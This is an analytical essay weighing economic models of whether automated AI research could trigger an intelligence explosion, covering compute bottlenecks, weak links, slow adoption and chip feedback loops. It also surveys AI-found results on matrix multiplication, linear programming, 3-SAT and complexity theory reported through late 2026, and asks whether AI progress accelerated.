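A ceiling on effort does not stop research, which can continue at several times its old speed. But it weakens the loop in which better software allows more copies and the copies write better software, since each doubling of the workforce adds less than the one before. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out when the loop can still explode on a fixed stock of chips:

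- If σ is above 1, the condition is the same as for copies alone, that λ (the exponent for duplicated work) exceeds β (the exponent for ideas getting harder to find).
- If σ is exactly 1, λ must exceed β even after it has been multiplied by labour's weight. With λ at 0.75, β at 0.5 and equal weights, 0.375 falls short of 0.5, so a case that exploded when labour was the only input no longer does.
- If σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to become easier to find as research goes on. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then have caused an explosion without any help from AI.

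### What AI companies' spending reveals

Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure σ, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They reasoned that a company's response to prices shows how easily it can replace one input with another. Computing had become far cheaper relative to researchers' pay, so if companies bought so much more of it that its share of their budgets grew, that would suggest the two inputs are substitutes.

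With this approach, the estimate of σ was 2.58, meaning that when researchers' pay rose by 1% relative to the price of computing, companies used about 2.6% more computing per researcher. A software explosion would then be possible if λ exceeded β.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a second model, in which the input that matters is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the scale of its largest models. These experiments need more computing as models grow, so each one can become more expensive even while computing gets cheaper. With this model, they estimated σ at −0.10. σ cannot meaningfully be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements.

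The same facts can support both answers. Suppose computing becomes ten times cheaper, pay doubles, and the largest models come to need 1,000 times as much computing. A company that used to spend half of its research budget on computing now spends 90% on it. Computing has become 20 times cheaper relative to pay, and the company has shifted its budget towards it, as one would expect if computing could replace researchers. But a full-scale experiment now costs 100 times as much, or 50 times as much relative to pay. By this measure, the company has shifted its budget towards the input that became more expensive, as one would expect if it couldn't do without full-scale experiments.

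The data do not settle which model is right. Whitfill and Wu point out that if raw computing were the right measure, adding the scale of training to the calculation should not have changed the result, yet it changed completely. But the second estimate has a serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of full-scale experiments the same for every company in every year, so the estimate can reflect only changes in the number of staff. They acknowledge that it could be badly wrong.

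The higher estimate is also less secure than it looks. It falls to 1.49 when they use only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculate the price of computing differently. They describe the results of these checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is on the other side of the line that decides whether a software explosion is plausible. (The margin of error around it does include 1.)

How much the need for experiments limits AI progress depends on how well small experiments predict what will work in large models. If researchers can learn what they need from experiments a thousandth of the full size, they can run 1,000 times as many. In Whitfill and Wu's model, this is a one-off gain that doesn't change the conditions for an intelligence explosion. But if AIs kept getting better at learning from small experiments, the constraint would keep loosening.

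### Weak links

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies the same reasoning to the whole economy. Charles Jones's equation for human research also underlies the models of a growing AI workforce. The paper treats production as a set of tasks that are all essential, so the scarcest ones limit total output. It sets σ, here the elasticity between tasks, at 0.3.

Suppose that machines could do some of these tasks in unlimited amounts and nothing else changed. If the tasks account for a share s of GDP, output grows by a factor of:

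(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software makes up about 2% of GDP, so unlimited software would raise output by 0.9% with σ at 0.3, and by 2% with σ at 0.5. Jones and Tonetti estimate that all the work people could do from a computer makes up roughly a third of GDP. An unlimited amount of that work would raise output by only 19% with σ at 0.3 (they give 18%). By this calculation, Gwern Branwen's billions of emulated people would make the economy less than a fifth larger if they could do only desk work.

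That figure is very sensitive to σ. Unlimited desk work would raise output by 50% if σ were 0.5, and would more than triple output if σ were 0.75. The calculation also assumes that none of this thinking leads to better machines for the remaining tasks, although defenders of the Singularity expect AIs to design such machines.

Jones and Tonetti's full model removes this second restriction. Economic output pays for research, research improves machines, and machines take over a task once they can do it more cheaply than people. This feedback speeds up growth, but slowly. If automation continues as it has across American private business, growth rises from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075, and people in 2060 are only 13% richer than they would have been without the acceleration. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040 and incomes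 become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always require people.

Tasks that machines can never do would eventually stop the acceleration. Jones and Tonetti give the examples of comforting a patient with dementia through a confused night and running a kindergarten class. If 5% of tasks were of this kind and machines did the other 95% without limit, output would grow 3.6-fold with σ at 0.3. After that, it would grow only as fast as people got better at the remaining 5%.

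These results depend on the low value of σ and on how quickly machines take over new tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimated the past rate of automation by asking ChatGPT to list essential tasks in each industry and judge how automated each one was in different years. They call this measurement "heroic". Even a perfect record of past automation would not show how quickly AI will automate the remaining tasks. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) says the two groups' forecasts differ largely because economists regard weak links as a serious constraint.

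Weak links could also make AI more dangerous. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that damaging a single link can do great harm, so someone could use an AI with superhuman programming skills to attack the financial system long before AI made anyone much richer. Other kinds of sudden and unpredictable change could therefore happen even if economic growth is slow.

### Whether research matters most

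Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect explosive growth but don't think research will be its main cause. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they note that American labour productivity has grown by about 1.9% a year since 1988. They attribute about 0.4 percentage points, a fifth of the total, to formal research and development. About half of the growth came from giving workers more equipment, and much of the rest from better management, practice and the spread of existing knowledge.

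The United States also spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour. Erdil and Barnett conclude that AI will create most of its value by doing ordinary jobs. The extra output could then be invested in more machines, and the economy could grow faster still, perhaps at ten times today's rate or more.

Their comparison covers the total value of automating each kind of work, and the result is different for a limited number of AI workers. They estimate that 1% more labour raises output by about 0.6%, while 1% more research raises it by about 0.12%. But 1% more labour takes 20 times as many workers as 1% more research. Each additional worker would therefore add about four times as much output in research as in ordinary work, once the discoveries had spread and as long as laboratories could also expand their equipment. Companies might still prefer ordinary work, because most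 of the benefit of a discovery goes to people who didn't pay for it.

Erdil and Barnett also doubt that AI will automate science before it automates everything else. They judged that only six of the 14 tasks that make up a medical scientist's job required abstract reasoning alone. The others involved things like preparing tissue samples and operating laboratory equipment. They argue that an AI that could do all 14 could already do most other jobs. This argument is convincing for medicine but less so for AI research, where nearly all the work takes place on computers.

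For AI research, they argue separately that a software explosion would be about as likely as not if researchers' effort were the only input. But they note that experimental computing and AI software have both been improving three- to fourfold a year, which suggests that experiments matter too. They found no good estimate of σ for AI research, so they borrowed a value of 0.7 from a study of labour and capital in American manufacturing. At that value, they argue, a software explosion would end before software became ten times as efficient.

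The formula for research effort shows why. If σ is 0.7 and labour and computing have equal weights, the ratio λ/β must exceed 2 at first for the feedback loop to speed up, compared with 1 if labour were the only input. That threshold rises to 3.7 once the workforce is ten times as large, and to 8.2 once it is 100 times as large. Even a strong feedback loop, with a ratio of 3, would begin to slow down before the workforce had grown tenfold.

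This conclusion relies almost entirely on the borrowed number. How well a factory can replace workers with machines is weak evidence of how well an AI laboratory can replace experiments with thought, and Erdil and Barnett concede that their evidence is too poor to rule out an explosion. They also note that programming libraries and AI coding tools have automated parts of research without a dramatic speed-up. This would be expected if the remaining tasks were weak links, but it does not show what would happen if AI took over those tasks too.

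### Slow adoption and human-level ceilings

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the main delay lies outside research. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products, and the spread of those products through society, each of which happens on its own timescale. In safety-critical and other consequential areas, they argue, adoption lags decades behind what the technology can do, because institutions, organisations and regulators can change only so fast. They also think that high scores on benchmarks and exams predict economic impact poorly.

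*AI as Normal Technology* counts even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. Both transformed society, but people had time to adapt. In his slides, Jones gives the more recent example of self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after a well-known 2005 race for driverless vehicles.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that greater intelligence would help little with some tasks. In chess, human limitations leave machines a lot of room to do better. In other areas, they argue, trained people already perform close to the best possible level, because the outcome depends on chance or on facts that nobody can know in advance. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

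Unlike a shortage of computing power, this limit would remain whatever inputs were added. It is plausible for elections, where polling errors and late events matter a lot. But as with Kaj Sotala's point about forecasting, the fact that a ceiling exists does not show that people are near it. Designing AI systems does not look like such a task. Algorithms have improved too much in recent decades to assume that human designers have reached the limit.

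The argument from slow adoption depends on people and institutions keeping control of the pace. This is a reasonable assumption for hospitals and courts, which have to answer for their mistakes. It is weaker for AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research the day they finish training it. They could make rapid progress internally while the rest of society was still adapting to an earlier model. *AI is not normal technology* replies that AI's effects may well be gradual at first, but that a gradual start does not show AI will continue to behave like earlier technologies.

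### Replies from software, chips and factories

In a 2025 paper for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson accept that a fixed stock of chips limits the number of experiments and that training each new model can take months. But better algorithms make both experiments and training more efficient. Eth and Davidson estimate that the computing needed to train or run a language model of a given ability halves about every six months. At that rate, the same chips could run four times as many experiments of a given kind after a year, and about 1,000 times as many after five years, even if AI did not speed up progress.

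This reply is sound only if experiments on models at a fixed level of ability remain useful. Whitfill and Wu observe that better algorithms do not increase the number of full-scale experiments a company can run. If the company uses each gain in efficiency to build a more capable model on the same chips, a full-scale experiment still needs as many chips as before. So the disagreement is again about whether researchers have to test their ideas at full scale.

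Even if software alone is not enough, AIs could help to make more and better chips. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, analyse three feedback loops. For each, they estimate r, the number of times output doubles when the total effort so far doubles. Progress accelerates if r is greater than 1. Their estimates assume that AI has already replaced all human work in the loop.

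| Feedback loop | What the AIs do | Estimated r | Chance that this loop alone accelerates | Chance when combined with the loops above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improve algorithms and training | about 1 | 50% | – |
| Chip technology | Design better chips | about 4 | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production | Build more chips, using robots | above 1 | 80% | 90% |

The combined chances are higher because the values of r are added together. A software loop with an r of 0.8, for example, would need only 0.2 from chips to reach the threshold.

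The evidence for software is mixed. Past improvements in efficiency give values of r of 0.8 for chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a common method of optimisation) and 1.4 for image recognition. After adjusting for gains in capability and for limited computing power for experiments, Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. For chip production, Davidson and colleagues argue that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, which gives an r of 1, and that any improvement the robots make to their own design raises it further. Scarce raw materials would lower r, but Davidson and colleagues note that innovation has so far more than made up for shortages.

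They describe this as a rough research note and leave out regulation and other human obstacles, so the overall chances are lower than those in the table. Their most important assumption is full automation, which removes weak links by definition. Jones and Tonetti's model also produces explosive growth once machines can do every task. The two sides differ mainly on how long it will take to automate the last tasks, especially the physical ones.

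In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) argue that a singularity requires less automation outside software. In their model, discoveries in one research field help others, and a larger economy pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and only 5% of tasks in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. This is a singularity in the strict sense, so Toby Ord's condition of ever shorter rounds applies. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn the result if AI takes over further tasks fast enough, and their argument depends on this condition.

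*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) helps explain why the condition matters so much. It separates improvements that make AI research labour cheaper from those that let AIs do tasks only people could do before. Suppose that σ between research tasks is 0.5 and people still do tasks that account for 10% of the cost. By Jones and Tonetti's formula, unlimited AI labour could then raise output at most tenfold. If AIs learned to do most of those tasks too, leaving people with 1%, this ceiling would rise to a hundredfold. Cheaper AIs therefore bring research closer to a ceiling that more capable AIs would raise. However, the paper's model covers only human bottlenecks, not shortages of computing power for experiments and training.

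A broader review, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), reports newer estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. It finds mixed evidence on whether computing would be a bottleneck. It judges that the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion, but that newer systems are probably approaching it. The estimated values of r would be enough for acceleration if labour were the only input, but with σ at 0.7 and equal weights, r would have to be more than 2 from the start.

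### Whether the limits come early or late

Almost everyone in this debate accepts that some bottleneck would eventually stop an intelligence explosion. Ord's paper for Forethought lists several possible limits, including the best performance silicon chips or neural networks can achieve and a lack of training data on things people rarely put into words. He adds that progress might stop well before the limits of intelligence itself. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, also treat the distance to the limits of software separately from the speed of progress.

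A maximum level of AI capability has little effect on progress while AI is far below it. In the standard equation for growth towards a maximum, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the maximum already reached. An AI at 1% of its maximum improves at 99% of the unrestricted rate, and one at half its maximum improves at half that rate. If the maximum were 1,000 times today's level, AI could improve a hundredfold before this effect slowed it by more than a tenth.

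Complementary inputs slow progress much earlier. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI imply a 700-fold increase in the research workforce. With λ at 0.5, that increase would speed up research about 26-fold if labour were the only input. If experimental computing stayed fixed and had the same weight as labour, research would be about 15 times as fast with σ at 2.58, 5 times with σ at 1, and only twice as fast with σ at 0.7. The two lower values of σ are compatible with a useful speed-up, but hardly with a sudden takeoff from software alone.

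The supply of computing power does not stay fixed, however. When labour is abundant and computing power is scarce, research effort grows roughly in step with computing power. An early bottleneck would therefore tie AI progress to the chip industry, whose output is growing quickly. The pace of progress would depend on how soon AIs and robots could speed up the building of chip factories and power stations.

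Jones's own forecasts still allow for rapid change. In his slides from May 2026, he writes that growth could explode, "but slowly". In his fastest scenario, in which machines throughout the economy improve at the pace of computers, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a post on the blog Bayesian Investor, forecasts at least 30% by then, on the expectation that automation will come earlier. Incomes take 35 years to double at 2% a year, less than six at 13%, and less than three at 30%. Bottlenecks as strong as Jones assumes would thus rule out an overnight transformation, but if automation were fast enough, they would only delay a Singularity in the loose sense by some years.

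## AI's record on algorithmic problems, and whether faster progress followed

AI systems now find algorithms that human researchers had sought for decades. If an intelligence explosion requires machines to surpass people on algorithmic tasks, two questions follow: whether machines have met that condition, and whether AI progress sped up when they did. They met one version of it decades ago, when computers began solving larger problems than unaided people can. The recent evidence concerns two harder tests: designing better algorithms, and efficiently solving kinds of problems that nobody could solve efficiently before.

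### AlphaEvolve and its successors

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses a language model to improve programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the procedure. A person supplies instructions, a first working program and an evaluator, a separate program that scores each candidate. The model proposes changes to the code, the evaluator runs and ranks the results, and the best correct programs go into a database that supplies the model's next starting points.

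AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns multiplying matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. The schoolbook method multiplies two 2 × 2 matrices with eight multiplications of ordinary numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven, plus some extra additions. A large matrix can be split into blocks that are treated as numbers, so the saving repeats at every level. Two 4 × 4 matrices take 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications this way, and AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve beat the best known method for 14 of the 54 matrix sizes tested and equalled it for 38.

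The new method saves one multiplication in 49, which is a small gain even when the method is applied repeatedly. For two matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, the schoolbook method needs about 1.07 billion multiplications and Strassen's needs 282 million, according to Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones*. Using the new method at all five levels of recursion would take 255 million, about a tenth fewer than Strassen's.

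Google gained more from less famous results. AlphaEvolve improved by 23% a kernel, a small and heavily used piece of code, that multiplies matrices during the training of Gemini models. Playtech's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI* reports that this cut Gemini's training time by about 1%. The saving was much smaller than 23% because the kernel accounted for only about a twentieth of the training time. Google DeepMind also reported that a scheduling rule from AlphaEvolve recovers 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing power on average. These savings are valuable for a company of that size, but halving the training time would take 69 successive savings of 1%.

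Other groups have since built similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which is open-source, equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine test problems. On one of these, packing 26 circles into a square, it passed AlphaEvolve's result using a small open model, with about 900 calls costing roughly $6. With a more capable Gemini model, it needed about 400 calls and $35. When a program can score every attempt, many cheap attempts can apparently make up for a weaker model.

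The evaluator is also the main restriction, because a person has to choose the problem and define success precisely enough for a program to measure it.

### A better method for matrices, and a limit

Theorists use an exponent to describe how the work of multiplying two matrices grows with their size. If multiplying two n × n matrices takes work proportional to n³, the exponent is 3, and doubling n multiplies the work by eight. The exponent cannot be below 2, because the answer has n² entries.

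| Method | Exponent | Growth in work when n doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Schoolbook | 3 | 8 times |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.807 | 7 times |
| Google DeepMind, August 2026 | 2.37117 | 5.2 times |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | 2.25 | 4.8 times |

The August result came partly from AlphaEvolve. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), researchers used it to rewrite the program that searches for better exponents. Each version of the program took about five hours to run on a single graphics chip. The result improved only slightly on the previous record of about 2.371. Two months later, an internal OpenAI model lowered the exponent to 2.25.

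On 24 November OpenAI proved that 2.25 is the best possible exponent for matrix multiplication. According to the Russian news report *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), any method that uses only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division needs at least n^2.25 ÷ 2 multiplications or divisions to multiply two n × n matrices. The proof does not cover methods that work directly on the binary digits of the numbers.

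Training and running AI models consists mostly of multiplying matrices, so this theorem is the kind of limit that critics of the Singularity have looked for. But it does not restrict AI much in practice. For 1,024-by-1,024 matrices, the minimum is about 3 million multiplications, and Strassen's method uses 95 times as many. The theorem also applies only to methods that compute the exact product of any two matrices. AI designers can use less precise numbers, skip entries that barely affect the result, or find a model that needs fewer multiplications.

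The faster method hasn't helped in practice either. *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, includes a comment that nobody has yet found a case in which the method beats existing software. An exponent describes how the number of operations grows as matrices become larger without limit, so a method with a lower exponent can still be slower at every size people use.

### Two open problems in optimisation

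OpenAI released two more results on 24 November, both about linear programming, the problem of finding the best mix of quantities when the goal and all the limits are weighted sums. For example, a bakery might want the most profitable combination of loaves and cakes, given how much flour and oven time it has. Each limit rules out some plans, and the plans that remain form a polyhedron, a shape with flat sides and one dimension for each quantity. One of its corners is a best plan. The simplex method, which George Dantzig devised in 1947, moves along the edges from corner to corner and never goes to a worse plan.

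The simplex method is fast in practice, but nobody could prove that any version of it always takes polynomial time. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan found a different algorithm that does. But the number of arithmetic steps it takes depends partly on how many digits the input numbers have, so a bakery that weighs its flour to the gram could need more steps than one that weighs it to the kilogram. An algorithm without this dependence is called strongly polynomial. The mathematician Stephen Smale listed finding one among his problems for the 21st century, and OpenAI's model has now found one.

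The optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), calls this one of the two big open problems in optimisation. The other was the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns the distance between corners. Warren Hirsch proposed in 1957 that you can get from any corner to any other using at most as many edges as the number of sides minus the number of dimensions. A cube has six sides and three dimensions, so the limit is three edges, which is always enough. According to Epoch AI's *The Hirsch Conjecture in Dimension 4*, Francisco Santos published a counterexample in 43 dimensions in 2012. His shape exceeded the limit by only one edge, and mathematicians still hoped that some fixed power of the number of sides would always be enough.

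OpenAI's model disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, and Lean confirmed the result. The mathematician Gil Kalai discussed it in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (2026). Some polyhedra have corners so far apart along the edges that no rule for choosing edges could make the simplex method polynomial in the worst case. This does not contradict the new algorithm for linear programming, because an algorithm does not have to follow the edges. *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial* (2026) had already shown in February that short routes between corners exist if they can also cross the interior in certain directions.

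Neither result makes NP-hard problems easy. Linear programming has been known to be in P since 1979, so the new algorithm gives a stronger guarantee for a problem that computers could already solve efficiently. The disproof rules out a hoped-for guarantee and does not provide a new method. In the travelling salesman problem, a tour either uses a road or doesn't, but linear programming allows solutions that use half of a road. The program that found the 85,900-point tour solved a long series of linear programs, excluding fractional answers step by step, and the number of steps can grow exponentially however efficient each one is.

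### NP-hard problems after October 2026

On the strongest reading of "surpass", AIs would have to solve NP-hard problems efficiently. They haven't, but in October they came closer than most complexity theorists had thought possible.

The result concerns 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem about logical formulas. Each formula is a set of conditions involving at most three variables each, and the task is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every condition holds. With 100 variables, there are about 10³⁰ ways to set them. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, proposed in 1999, held that any algorithm for 3-SAT takes exponentially growing time in the worst case. Researchers based hundreds of papers on it. Infobae's *OpenAI asegura que un modelo sin publicar refutó una hipótesis matemática* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis on 16 October and had a version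 ready for Lean a day later. According to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026), an internal Claude model found the central algorithm of another refutation on the same day without human input.

Aaronson (2026) writes in *More podcasts, conversations, talks* that the running time of OpenAI's algorithm for n variables grows roughly like exp(n/√log n). This is slower than exponential growth but much faster than any polynomial. A rough calculation suggests that the algorithm helps little in practice. The best earlier algorithms take about 1.307ⁿ steps. Using natural logarithms and ignoring the constants that Aaronson's formula leaves out, the new algorithm becomes faster only above 1.1 million variables. At that size, the number of steps has more than 130,000 digits for both.

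Ordinary software already solves many practical formulas of this kind. Ryan Williams, one of the experts OpenAI asked to examine the refutation, says in Mediafax's *OpenAI anunță o descoperire surprinzătoare* that people solve satisfiability problems "all the time in practice", for example to check that hardware or software works correctly. Progress on the worst case has been largely unrelated to progress on useful cases here.

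Another AI result makes the sceptics' case somewhat stronger. OpenAI's model also proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns systems of simple equations. It states that even when some assignment of values satisfies 99% of the equations, finding one that satisfies at least 1% is NP-hard. In an abstract posted on Aaronson's blog, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz notes that this determines the best possible approximations for many optimisation problems. Gwern Branwen argued that hard problems matter less because people can settle for good-enough answers. But for some problems, a program that guarantees a good-enough answer in every case is now provably as hard to find as one that guarantees a perfect answer. This result too concerns the worst case, and it does not apply to every problem. For delivery routes on a flat map, polynomial-time methods can still come as close to the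 shortest tour as anyone wants.

### Whether P versus NP will be next

P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, but in late November OpenAI and Anthropic had each proved VP ≠ VNP, its closest algebraic relative. The result concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a matrix with formulas that differ only in some minus signs. The determinant is easy to compute. Leslie Valiant proposed in 1979 that the permanent is not, and the new proofs show that computing it with additions and multiplications takes more than any polynomial number of steps.

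Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that Scott Aaronson wrote after that week's results that, for the first time, he felt a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far off. But Lance Fortnow, another complexity theorist, predicts in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that neither a person nor a machine will find a proof in his lifetime. He compares using language models on the problem to getting many cavemen to cooperate on reaching the moon.

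Some of Fortnow's earlier reasons no longer hold. In June he wrote on Computational Complexity (2026) that for every AI proof there were hundreds of problems on which AI had made no progress. He also saw a "huge chasm" between the combinatorial puzzles AI had solved and the Millennium problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. In October OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and obtained 372 families of results, or about one for every eleven problems. By late November, AI had helped settle two of the Millennium problems, the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid flow.

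His main reason, which is stronger, is that a proof of P ≠ NP must show that every possible efficient program fails, and nobody has a good approach to this. VP ≠ VNP covers only calculations made of additions and multiplications, and ordinary programs may be far more powerful. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed that a result in OpenAI's paper on matrices implies a new minimum for the number of logic gates needed to check a list for duplicates. This minimum grows slightly faster than the length of the list, whereas fifty years of research on comparable problems had produced only minimums that grow in proportion to the length. But a proof of P ≠ NP along these lines would need a minimum that grows faster than every polynomial.

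Fortnow and Aaronson both believe that P ≠ NP and disagree only about when someone will prove it. A proof would matter less to the Singularity than one might expect, because it would confirm a premise that defenders of the Singularity already accept. A fast algorithm for NP-hard problems would matter more. Fortnow thinks it would "optimize everything" and help to cure diseases, but he does not expect one to exist.

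### Whether AI progress sped up

Aaronson wrote that the week of the November results was much like he had always imagined the start of an AI singularity. Freedom Bunker's *Top Computer Scientist Warns AI Labs Hiding “Bombshells”* (2026) quotes his hope that it would affect only "our little corner of the world that involves hard math problems".

Eliezer Yudkowsky expects AI's success in mathematics to carry over to AI research. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he argues that the same methods should work for anything one can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* says the skill might not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, but concludes that "nobody knows for sure". Some AI research fits Yudkowsky's description.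 For example, a program can measure how quickly a kernel runs. But testing whether a new training method works for the largest models can take months and many chips.

Google DeepMind looked for a significant speed-up in its own work and did not find one. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code, but its internal index of AI capability kept rising at a steady rate. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

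Others at the company have given a different impression. In September Logan Kilpatrick, a member of its technical staff, said that a feedback loop was already visible and pointed to new Gemini versions arriving every few weeks. At the end of November Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, told the *Financial Times* that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in the abilities of the lab's models (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). He did not say how large the effect was (unwire.hk, 2026, *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督*).

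Both accounts could be true, because Google released more models after the October report and AI may have contributed more to them. Still, the report relied on measurements, while Kavukcuoglu was describing his own company's products as it competed with rivals. Frequent releases are also weak evidence of faster progress, since a company can spread the same improvement over more versions.

The October finding is consistent with AI having kept progress at Google steady when it would otherwise have slowed, much as growing research budgets did for Moore's law. Whether a rise on an index looks steady also depends on the index's scale, as with chess ratings.

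Outside the companies, Epoch AI tracks progress with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The highest score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, five points above the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At the earlier rate, a five-point gain would take just over four months. Epoch AI judged the new score to be above the trend, and reported a week later that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched it.

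Two companies reached this level at almost the same time, which makes an accidental result less likely. But progress always comes in jumps, with new models, so a couple of scores above the trend line could mark the start of faster growth or a single step up. The index also doesn't show what caused the jump. The November theorems did not cause it, because Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, before OpenAI and Anthropic published the theorems. OpenAI's matrix multiplication method came earlier, in October, but it doesn't make computers faster in practice. If AI sped up AI research, it probably did so through ordinary work such as writing code, running experiments and improving kernels.

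### What the record can settle

AI has surpassed people at designing some algorithms. It found methods for multiplying matrices and solving linear programs that human experts had sought for decades without success. By early December 2026, this had not brought about a Singularity in any of the three senses. Superhuman performance on some well-specified algorithmic problems is therefore not enough to cause a rapid takeoff within a few months.

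A defender of Good's argument can reply that it requires a machine that is better than people at designing intelligent machines, not at multiplying matrices, and that AI has not yet shown this ability. The reply is reasonable, but it implies that "algorithmic tasks" is too broad a description of what an intelligence explosion needs. The defender can also say that a few months are too short a test, because training one new generation of models takes about that long. If the index keeps rising faster than 14 points a year through 2027, and companies can trace the extra growth to research that AIs did, the case for sufficiency will look stronger.

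The same record cannot show whether superhuman algorithmic performance is necessary. Proving it unnecessary would require observing a takeoff among AIs that lacked it, such as Branwen's emulated people. The chance to observe one has probably passed, because AI already designs some algorithms better than people do. Any takeoff from now on will involve machines with this ability, whether or not the takeoff depends on it.

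It is also hard to tell how much each cause contributes, because better algorithms, more copies and more computing power arrived together. While AI was learning to design algorithms, the price of running a model of given ability was falling fast, and companies were buying chips as fast as factories could make them. Alphabet, Google's parent company, expects to spend about $205 billion on AI infrastructure and related projects in 2026, according to Mathur. The three causes also reinforce each other, since a more efficient kernel frees chips to run more copies. A capability index measures only their combined result. A company could isolate the effect of the algorithms by giving two research teams the same chips and the same number of AI assistants, and letting only one team use algorithms that AI had designed.
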